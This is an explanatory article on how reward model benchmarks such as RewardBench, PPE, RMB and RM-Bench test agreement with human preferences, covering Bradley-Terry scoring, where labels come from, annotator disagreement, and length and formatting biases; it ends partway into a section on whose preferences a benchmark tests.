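# Reward model benchmarks: how they test agreement with human preferences, and where their prompts come from

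## What a reward model is and how a benchmark tests it

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a user's request (the prompt) and a language model's reply (the response) and returns a score meant to reflect how good people would find the reply. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a reward model on many such choices so that it can score new responses. A reward model benchmark tests these scores on a fixed collection of prompts and responses, for which the benchmark's makers have already decided which response should score highest.

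### What developers use the scores for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook of the same name (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the "policy model", writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model.

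Human judgement is used early in this process, but in the last step the policy model learns from the reward model alone. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy model learns to write long answers. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy model close to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to raise its score.

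Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without further training. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a third use, filtering training data: developers sample many responses, rank them with a reward model and keep the best as examples for the next round of training, as Meta did for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size, which affects how much training changes the language model.

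### From human choices to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, to which they add a small output layer that produces a single number. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people chose and one of which they rejected. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

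$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum gives 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 imply the same 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. A score therefore means little by itself. A 4.5 may be high for one reward model and low for another, and Malik and colleagues converted all scores to ranks before comparing how different reward models scored the same texts.

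Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the human choice badly. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}\right).$$

If people chose the response that scored 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the one that scored 1.0, the loss is 1.31, and the training step shifts the scores more strongly in the opposite direction. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's but never reaches zero, so training rewards a wide gap as well as the right order.

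### One benchmark item, step by step

The basic benchmark item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, which is built from such items. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The benchmark can also test models trained with DPO. Their implicit score for a response is the probability that the trained model generates it divided by the probability that its starting model does.

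A real item comes from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark about small errors and misleading style. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct response says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second response is identical except for one word: it has "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong. A third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. An openly available reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave them these scores:

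| Response | Score | Result against the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 4.48 | |
| Wrong by one word, short | 4.47 | Hit, by 0.01 |
| Wrong by the same word, longer | 4.66 | Miss, by 0.18 |

In the hit, the correct answer leads by only 0.01, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 50.2% chance that it is the better one. The benchmark still awards the same full point as for a lead of 5. The miss suggests that the model gave more weight to a little extra length than to a factual error.

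Some benchmarks compare one chosen response with several rejected ones and count a hit only if the chosen response scores higher than all of them. Under this rule the cat item is a miss, because the long wrong answer scored highest. RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, uses this rule for most of its items. In one of them, the prompt is to identify the type of triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response concludes that it is "acute scalene", and three rejected responses conclude that it is "obtuse".

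Pairwise accuracy is the share of hits among all pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which } r_c > r_r}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A reward model that scored at random would average 50% when choosing between two responses, and 25% where one chosen response is compared with three rejected ones. On a set of 100 pairs, random scoring would give a result between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Five of RewardBench's subsets have fewer than 50 pairs, so small differences on a single subset mean little. A result well below 50% on a large set means the reward model is following a cue that favors the wrong response. Liu and colleagues found this when they gave the wrong response the more attractive style, and even leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6%.

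### How LLM judges take the same tests

An LLM judge is a general language model that developers prompt to say which response is better. It needs no preference training. Developers typically instruct the judge to compare two responses for helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their length and order, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The benchmark then records whether the verdict matches the label.

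The order of the answers can still sway a judge's verdict, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) presents each pair twice, with the order swapped, and averages the results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 32 responses per prompt for part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Judges cannot easily compare 32 texts at once, so the team drew separate pairs from each set. Four responses are few enough to compare together, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows judges the prompt with RewardBench 2's four responses in shuffled order and has them pick the best. Malik and colleagues tried both this method and a separate rating from 1 to 10 for each response, and reported whichever worked better for the judge.

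When a language model acts as the judge, its accuracy depends a good deal on the wording of its instructions, so its result reflects both the model and the prompt. In PPE's test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones, Claude 3.5 reached an accuracy of 0.68 with one standard judging prompt and 0.59 with another. The best dedicated reward model reached 0.69.

Whether judges or dedicated reward models do better is not settled. Lambert writes that judges tend to do worse. On RewardBench in 2024, the best open judge scored 75.4 and the best reward model 89.0. But on RMB, a benchmark by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o, used as a judge, led with 0.738, and the best dedicated reward model scored 0.712. The labels in RMB came from another version of GPT-4, so some of GPT-4o's lead may come from the similarity between the two models.

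### Two kinds of right answer

In a preference-agreement benchmark, the right answer is the one that people, or a model standing in for them, preferred. Correctness benchmarks instead check answers against a standard such as a unit test for program code, a known solution to a mathematical problem, or a verified fact. PPE contains both kinds. Its preference set has 16,038 pairs with votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Its correctness set takes problems from five established tests, including MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following exact instructions), and uses each test's own checker to mark every sampled response right or wrong.

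Malik and colleagues chose correctness labels because preferences are partly subjective, and a benchmark built on preferences turns one group's taste into a target. There is an equally clear case for preference labels, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no automatic check for correctness, and reward models exist to handle those requests. Frick and colleagues connect the two kinds of label by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That may well hold for experts who verify the answer, but it is a less safe assumption for a visitor who skims two fluent replies.

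Benchmarks that test correctness and benchmarks that test human preferences seem to rank the reward models someone might actually use rather differently. Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models through several benchmarks, and scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.95 with PPE's correctness set and 0.89 with its preference set (1 would be perfect agreement). But three of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on preference data with the labels flipped, which are easy to identify with any benchmark. Over the other 14, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.81 with the correctness set and only about 0.46 with the preference set. These exact figures deserve little weight, because 14 models is a small sample and their preference scores all lie within four points of each other.

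Both kinds test the reward model. A downstream evaluation tests the finished language model, after RLHF or with best-of-N sampling. Developers ultimately care about this evaluation, but it is expensive because each candidate reward model requires its own training run. The same test can be used both as a downstream evaluation and in a reward model benchmark. When MATH is used as a downstream evaluation, the language model writes solutions and a checker marks them. In PPE, the solutions already exist, and the reward model only has to score the correct ones higher.

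The source of a benchmark's prompts is independent of the source of its labels. RewardBench 2 is the best-known benchmark to use new prompts from real users. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished requests from people who agreed to share their chatbot conversations through a project called WildChat. But it is still a correctness benchmark, and users did not vote on its responses.

| Benchmark | Paper | Prompts | Labels |
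|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | Existing tests and datasets | Mostly correctness |
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | Existing tests and datasets | Correctness |
| PPE, correctness set | Frick and colleagues | Existing tests | Correctness |
| PPE, preference set | Frick and colleagues | New, from Chatbot Arena users | Human votes |
| RMB | Zhou and colleagues | Real users, mainly from published WildChat data | GPT-4 ratings |
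| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | Mostly new, from WildChat users | Correctness |

A single check can't decide every label in RewardBench. Some pairs in its chat section compare a response by GPT-4 Turbo with one by the far weaker Alpaca 7B, or a highly rated response with a poorly rated one, so the better response is better in general rather than on one point that can be checked.

### From RewardBench to the specialised tests of 2026

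Before RewardBench appeared in March 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of older preference datasets. Three broader benchmarks followed in October 2024: RMB, PPE and RM-Bench. Around the same time, researchers began to publish more specialized benchmarks, such as M-RewardBench for languages other than English, RewardMATH for mathematics, VL-RewardBench for images and PRMBench for single steps of reasoning. RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025 and later appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026).

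The new benchmarks of 2026 are mostly specialised. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long texts, LegalRewardBench covers legal questions, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers reports compiled by AI research assistants. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which has reward models compare whole sequences of actions by an AI agent that uses software tools. Accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew longer. Two other papers question whether one response is right for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for measuring general quality when a good answer often depends on who is asking. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each prompt and tested whether reward models could match them to different users' tastes. The best of the 24 models tested picked the right response 49.27% of the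 time.

The general benchmarks remain the common standard for comparing reward models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB and RM-Bench, and *RightDiff* (2026) still uses the original RewardBench from 2024.

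## How human preference labels are collected

A preference label records someone's choice between responses to the same prompt. Benchmark makers get these choices from the annotators of older training datasets, visitors to a public website, annotators they recruit themselves, or a language model used in place of people. These judges have different information and tend to make different mistakes.

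### Test sets from older training data

Researchers who collect preferences to train a reward model often set some aside for testing. According to Lambert and colleagues, annotators usually read a prompt and two responses, then choose the better one, declare a tie, or mark on a scale how much better one is. Some projects ask them to rank four or more responses at once.

RewardBench included four of these held-out sets in a section called Prior Sets. Two came from Anthropic, one with 6,192 pairs about helpfulness and one with 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stanford Human Preferences supplied 1,741 pairs and OpenAI's research on summarisation supplied 9,000. OpenAI's annotators compared summaries, while the Stanford researchers inferred preferences from Reddit users' votes on comments. Those votes also depend on how many people saw each comment.

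The four sets hold 17,154 pairs, nearly six times as many as the rest of RewardBench, but they have little influence on the final score. Lambert and colleagues averaged the accuracies on the four sets, so the 221 Anthropic pairs count as much as the 9,000 summaries. They then gave Prior Sets half the weight of each other section:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

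ArmoRM, the best open reward model in the original paper, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for an overall score of 89.0. Prior Sets makes up 11% of the total, and each of its four datasets less than 3%. The team gave Prior Sets a low weight because they considered it noisy and its tasks not clearly defined. On the Anthropic and summarisation data, disagreement among annotators limits accuracy to somewhere between 60% and 70%.

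Even at half weight, the old labels can change the ranking. StableLM 2 12B Chat, a model trained with DPO, averaged 81.0 on the four main sections, ahead of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B at 79.8. But it scored 48.4 on Prior Sets, slightly worse than guessing, while RM-Mistral-7B scored 75.3. This put StableLM behind overall, at 77.4 to 79.3. Other DPO models also did badly on these sets.

Familiarity with the data may explain part of the gap. A held-out set usually shares its annotators, instructions and types of prompt with the training data, so a reward model trained on that data can learn the annotators' habits and score well without being good at predicting other people's preferences. Lambert and colleagues point out that two models with strong results on Prior Sets, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, had trained on the matching training data. The Starling reward models also did well without having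 trained on it, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Models can't gain this advantage from some newer training datasets, such as UltraFeedback, because those datasets have no published test set.

### Votes by Chatbot Arena users

The labels in PPE's preference set come from Chatbot Arena users, who vote on responses to their own prompts. In each comparison, which the site calls a battle, the user chooses one of two responses or declares a tie. These users know better than any outsider what they wanted, but they may not know whether a response is true.

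Frick and colleagues first chose 20 models that were popular and did well on the site. They favoured models that had gone through RLHF, because they expected those models' responses to be harder for reward models to judge. This selection probably also makes the labels noisier, since voters had to choose between the same closely matched responses.

The team then drew 50,000 battles between these models. Some models appear on the site far more often than others, so the team weighted the draw to give all 20 an equal share. Without this step, a reward model's score could depend heavily on how it rated one popular chatbot. The team then deleted duplicates, used a Microsoft Azure tool to remove conversations with personal information, and used OpenAI's moderation service to remove potentially harmful ones. They drew the final 16,038 pairs from what remained.

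Because the last filter removes harmful requests, the set can't test whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a dangerous or offensive answer, as 490 of RewardBench's pairs do. The remaining prompts are still quite varied. Frick and colleagues class 5,195 of them as hard, 4,583 as tests of following instructions and 2,564 as mathematics, and a prompt can belong to more than one class. They report separate scores for these classes.

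The 6,120 voters cast an average of about 2.6 votes each. Frick and colleagues argue that a crowd of this size keeps the benchmark from fitting one individual's taste. That is true of the set as a whole, but each pair has only one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so a careless vote becomes the label with no other votes to outweigh it.

Language coverage is similarly uneven. The prompts span more than 121 languages, but 8,842 of the pairs, or 55%, are in English. Chinese has 1,823 and Russian 1,779, followed by German (568), Korean (338) and Japanese (321). The other languages have 2,367 pairs in total, an average of about 20 each. An accuracy of 65% on the Japanese pairs would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and most languages have too few pairs to support any separate conclusion.

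Frick and colleagues leave out tied battles when they compute accuracy. If ties counted, a reward model would miss nearly all of them, because it almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. But leaving them out also discards useful information. If a voter found two responses equally good and a reward model scores one far above the other, the model's accuracy doesn't fall.

Single votes are noisy, but large numbers of them are much more informative. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate dedicated reward model on this set, agreed with 66.6% of the votes. Frick and colleagues also ranked the 20 chatbots by each reward model's choices and compared that ranking with the one from the votes. The correlation was 0.93 for Athene-RM-70B. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 battles on average, enough for many individual errors to cancel out.

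New votes are also easy to collect. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the published pairs may leak into training data, and propose collecting a fresh set from the site whenever necessary. A fresh set would also cover newer chatbots and reflect any change in what people like. But scores from different editions would not be directly comparable, so developers would have to retest older reward models.

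### Recruited annotators

Benchmark makers have more control when they recruit annotators, because they can write instructions, give the same pair of answers to several annotators and measure how often those annotators agree. However, the annotators judge answers to other people's requests and have to guess what those people wanted.

PandaLM's test set contains labels of this kind, which cover subjective qualities such as clarity and formality as well as how well a response follows instructions. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference data also comes from recruited annotators. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduces a judge called RRM that writes out its reasoning before it chooses, compares results on PandaLM's test set with results on RewardBench:

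| Model | RewardBench | Agreement with PandaLM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 76.6 |
| RRM-32B | 91.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4 | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 72.3 | 75.2 |

GPT-4 scores almost 14 points higher than JudgeLM-33B on RewardBench but almost 9 points lower on PandaLM's labels. The reversal seems odd because JudgeLM's developers trained it on data generated by GPT-4. The scores come from several papers, so different judging instructions may explain some of the reversal. But a judge can also be good at spotting verifiable errors and still disagree with annotators about clarity or tone.

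RMB (Zhou et al.) recruited annotators on a smaller scale, to check GPT-4's labels. They were undergraduate and graduate students, paid per completed pair. Three of them judged each pair independently and could not declare a tie. The paper reports that they agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. Harmlessness is probably easier to agree on because the question is often whether a response refuses a dangerous request.

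### GPT-4 in place of people

RMB has 10,067 pairs for helpfulness and 7,064 for harmlessness. Paying three people to judge every pair would have been expensive, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo instead. For each prompt, it first listed up to five key features that a good response should have. It then rated each response separately from 1 to 5, with half points possible. A response with none of the features received 1, one with three received 3, and one with all five received 5.

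The team then paired responses to the same prompt that had different ratings. They excluded pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more, which would have been too easy, and balanced wide and narrow gaps. In some pairs, the chosen response is rated only half a point higher, so a slightly different judgment of one feature could reverse the label.

If two responses are equally harmless, the more useful one should receive the higher harmlessness rating. For example, a flat refusal to answer a question about privacy rates lower than a response that declines the risky part and offers suitable guidance.

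Zhou and colleagues gave the student annotators a random sample of 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench to see whether people would choose the same way. From a further sample, they kept only the comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. They used this "golden set" to compare different ways of rating.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| RMB's labels with annotators | 75.4% | 78.0% |
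| RewardBench's labels with annotators | 74.8% | 89.1% |
| Golden set: GPT-4, two stages | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| Golden set: GPT-4, one stage | 76.0% | 85.6% |
| Golden set: Claude 3 Opus, two stages | 85.4% | 87.1% |

Listing the features first raised GPT-4's agreement with the annotators by about 9 points on helpfulness and 12 on harmlessness. The choice of judge made almost no difference on helpfulness, but on harmlessness Claude 3 Opus trailed GPT-4 by more than 10 points. The golden set overstates how well every method agrees with people, though, because it leaves out the pairs on which people disagreed.

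On the ordinary sample, the GPT-4 labels for helpfulness matched people's choices about as often as RewardBench's labels did. The difference between 75.4% and 74.8% is well within the margin of error, which is about six points for a sample of 200. The gap on harmlessness is larger, and Zhou and colleagues attribute it to RewardBench's simpler question of only whether a response refuses or does harm.

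The check is weaker because the annotators were not fully independent of GPT-4. Before choosing, they read GPT-4's list of key features, along with five more from Claude 3 Opus, and selected the five they considered most important. People who start from a judge's criteria tend to reach that judge's conclusions, so agreement might well be lower with annotators who saw only the prompt and the responses.

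Language models also appear to agree with RMB's labels more often than people do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, agreed with the labels on 83.8% of the helpfulness pairs, while the human annotators agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time. The human figure comes from a small sample, so the exact gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a model near the top of RMB's ranking can move up by agreeing with GPT-4 where people would not.

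### Preference labels or correctness labels

Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels in RewardBench 2 because they did not want developers to tune reward models to one group's taste. Their argument assumes that developers tune their models to benchmarks, and there is some evidence that they do. Scores on the original RewardBench predicted scores on RewardBench 2 well for reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, but less well for other developers' models. The team suspects that some of those developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

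Arena votes also probably depend partly on presentation, a taste that a developer might not want to copy. Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and had Arena users compare the resulting language models. When they corrected the comparison results for style, PPE's preference set predicted them slightly less well, while its correctness set did as well as before.

Correctness labels reduce the role of taste, but benchmark designers still have to decide what counts as correct. One prompt in RewardBench 2's safety domain asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response refuses because of the risk of infection and scarring, and the rejected ones give instructions. Many adults would prefer the instructions, perhaps with a warning about hygiene. Malik and colleagues say they were conservative in areas where users might disagree about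 what a model should do, and they checked every safety item by hand. The label is still a value judgement, and a developer who tunes a reward model to it adopts that judgement.

For RewardBench 2's factuality domain, two language models independently judged whether each response was accurate. Malik and colleagues kept a label only when both models agreed, and checked a selection of the results by hand. This removes many random errors, but an error that both models make can still end up in the labels. Factuality and safety together account for about half of the benchmark's prompts and a third of its final score.

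Frick and colleagues, by contrast, rejected both LLM judges and expert annotators as sources of truth because either would introduce its own bias. They argued that votes from a large and diverse crowd give an unbiased estimate of what people prefer in real use. "Unbiased" is too strong, because the votes represent people who visit Chatbot Arena and choose to vote, and more than half of their prompts are in English. The objection to experts is also hard to reconcile with the other half of PPE, where they justify correctness labels by assuming that experts would prefer correct answers.

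Distrust of LLM judges has better support, because their agreement with human voters can depend on the prompt. Judges can match the voters closely. A panel of several judges agreed with 68.6% of the votes in PPE, slightly more than the best dedicated reward model. With one standard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking of the 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the voters' ranking, but with another standard prompt the correlation fell to 0.85. A benchmark that used only LLM judges could not show which prompt worked better, because that requires human votes for comparison.

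Neither argument justifies using one kind of label for everything. When someone can verify an answer, a human vote adds little and may be wrong because the voter missed an error. For a story or a tactful email, a human choice is noisy but is still the most direct evidence available. The two kinds of label also seem to test different abilities. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares its 32B judge, which reasons before giving a verdict, with a second 32B judge trained on the same data to give its verdict immediately. It reports that reasoning raised accuracy from 90.9% to 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning section, where most answers are checkable, but only from 76.7% to 78.8% on PandaLM's human labels.

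## What limits agreement with human preferences

Reward models score much lower on agreement with human votes than on RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, scores 95.1 on RewardBench but picks the winner in only 64.2% of the votes in PPE's preference set. It misses the other 36% partly because of its own faults and partly because people don't all prefer the same response.

### The limit set by the votes

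Suppose that 75% of people prefer response A in every pair in a test, and that each label is the vote of one randomly chosen person. A reward model that always picks A matches the majority on every pair but scores only 75% on average, because about a quarter of the labels come from people who preferred B. No reward model can beat that average without information about the individual voters.

In real data, people agree more on some pairs than on others. If $p_i$ is the share of people who prefer A in pair $i$, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect over $n$ pairs is

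$$\text{limit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1 - p_i).$$

A test also has a limit of 75% if people all agree on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half. The limit alone therefore doesn't show whether people disagree a little on every pair or a lot on some of them.

Noise also shrinks the differences between reward models' scores. In the first example, a model that agrees with the majority on a share $q$ of the pairs scores $0.75q + 0.25(1-q)$, or $0.25 + 0.5q$. A model that scores 66.6% would agree with the majority on 83% of the pairs, and one that scores 68.6% would agree on 87%, so a two-point gap in scores would reflect a four-point gap in agreement with the majority.

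The limit is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree. In the first example, the limit is 75%, but two random voters choose the same response only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). In general, if two random voters agree in a share $a$ of cases, the limit lies between $a$ and $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. It is at the lower end when voters either agree completely or split evenly on each pair, and at the upper end when they split in the same proportion on every pair. For an agreement of 70%, the limit is between 70% and 82%. Nobody can calculate this range for PPE, because each of its pairs has only one vote.

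### Scores on human votes

Frick and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the longer response. It agreed with 59.8% of PPE's votes, compared with 66.6% for the best dedicated reward model and 68.6% for the best panel of LLM judges. The rule did slightly better than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters and agreed with 59.3%.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten reward models agreed with 59.2% to 64.6% of the same votes. Athene-RM-8B, from 2024, scored highest. The paper's own two models, which learned from users' follow-up messages to chatbots instead of preference pairs, scored 61.6% and 62.5%. The test has thousands of votes, so chance shifts each score by less than a percentage point either way.

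Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report higher figures in *DualEval*, a method for ranking language models that relies partly on reward model scores. They checked two reward models against human votes from the Arena site. One is a proprietary model that LM Arena, which runs the site, trained on more than five million preference pairs. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

| Type of request | Pairs | LM Arena's model | Public model |
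|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Agreement over all 891 pairs works out at about 75% for LM Arena's model and 62% for the public one. The samples are small, and the 87.5% for mathematics has a margin of error of about six points. The prompts also differ from PPE's, so the 75% doesn't show that reward models have improved by that much since 2024.

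Comparing the two models is more informative because they judged the same pairs. Noisy votes set the same limit for both, so the 13-point gap must come from the models. Most of the public model's shortfall from that limit may therefore be avoidable. LM Arena's model learned from a vast number of human choices, which probably taught it this particular crowd's preferences. That would help it predict Arena votes without necessarily making it better at predicting what other people want.

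Votes on mathematics seem easier to predict. The best panel of judges in PPE agreed with 73.6% of them, five percentage points above its overall agreement rate. A mathematical answer is often either right or wrong, so votes depend less on taste.

### Careless votes and real disagreement

Careless voting alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. If everyone preferred the same response but a tenth of voters clicked at random, the limit on agreement would fall only to 95%. Half of all votes would have to be random to lower it to 75%.

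*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for other explanations in two datasets with several judgements per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who rated both responses from 1 to 5. The team called a pair divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divisive, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

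These shares can be used to roughly estimate the limit. If people split evenly on every divisive pair and agreed completely on the rest, a perfect predictor of the majority would score about 80% on MultiPref and 88% on HelpSteer2. Both assumptions are crude, and Arena users may well disagree more or less than these annotators did.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the response pairs that annotators disagreed on and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Formatting played a part in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. For example, when a user tells a chatbot to "pretend you are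 a postgresql server", the chatbot describes itself as a database in one response and displays a command prompt in the other, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, appeared in only 14% and 24% of the cases. The team concludes that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. That seems plausible, but the researchers categorized the cases by what they saw in the responses, which doesn't show what the annotators were thinking. Annotators can also disagree about a long answer and a short one because some of them didn't read the long one.

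Reward models trained in the usual way do little to distinguish pairs of responses that divide annotators from pairs on which they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, using labels that combined the annotators' judgements. Where annotators agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was still 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, compared with 0.86 where most saw a tie. Training a policy model on such scores pushes it almost as strongly towards one side's taste as towards something everyone wants.

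The researchers' alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number, so it can represent disagreement. It scored 0.16 higher at distinguishing pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this improvement, because it only records which response scored higher.

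What counts as noise also depends on what the developers want. Peng and colleagues found that users often complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a sensitive request. They treated these complaints as noise and used a language model to find and correct 572 of them, about 0.3% of their 186,000 training examples. Without the correction, the smaller of their two models fell from 90.4% to 28.5% accuracy on RM-Bench's harmful requests, where refusing is right. Its accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

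The users who complained presumably wanted an answer, so their feedback reflected a real preference that conflicted with the developers' safety policy. Such labels can do far more damage than careless ones, because random errors partly cancel out, while these complaints all pushed the model away from refusing.

### Length and formatting

Arena users chose the longer response in roughly 60% of PPE's decisive votes, so a reward model can gain accuracy by favouring longer responses. Frick and colleagues also report results for votes in which the shorter response won. Starling-RM-34B matched 62.9% of all votes but only 39.2% of these, and Athene-RM-70B fell from 66.6% to 55.8%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the highest agreement on this subset, at 62.7%, although overall it did worse than always choosing the longer response.

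If most people prefer longer answers, some decline is expected, since even a perfect predictor of the majority will do worse on votes selected because the shorter answer won. But a result as low as 39% suggests that Starling often chose the longer response when something about the shorter one had persuaded a person.

A vote for a detailed but incorrect answer doesn't show whether the voter likes detail or missed the error. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by using answers known to be correct or incorrect. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat section, the correct answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) in the short version, 351 in the detailed plain-text version and 423 in the Markdown version.

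The benchmark compares each correct version with each incorrect version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response is more elaborate in style than the incorrect one in the three "easy" comparisons, equally elaborate in the three "normal" ones, and less elaborate in the three "hard" ones. A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well on all three kinds, while one that always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

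Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and the best averaged 70.1% over all the comparisons. *WildReward* gives more recent results, which also show how the same models did on PPE's votes:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-8B | 89.8 | 76.6 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
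| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 63.6 |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 59.2 |

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B's score drops by 44 points from the easy comparisons to the hard ones, although the facts in the answers are the same. Even when the styles match, none of the ten models in the paper scores above 80%, so style isn't the only weakness. WildReward-8B has the smallest drop in the table. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong, so a model trained on their complaints learns not to favor answers for their length.

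Resistance to style doesn't seem to help a reward model predict votes. Across all ten models, agreement with PPE's votes correlates at about 0.60 with accuracy on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and at about −0.45 with accuracy on its hard ones. Ten models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result makes sense if voters themselves like elaborate answers. A developer who picks a reward model by its agreement with votes may therefore get one that is easier to fool with formatting, which is a reason to read the two tests together.

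### Whose preference a benchmark tests

When people want different things, a reward model has to do more than predict the majority's preference. In three benchmarks from 2026, the right answer depends on the needs of a particular user, the wording of a request or the standards of a profession.

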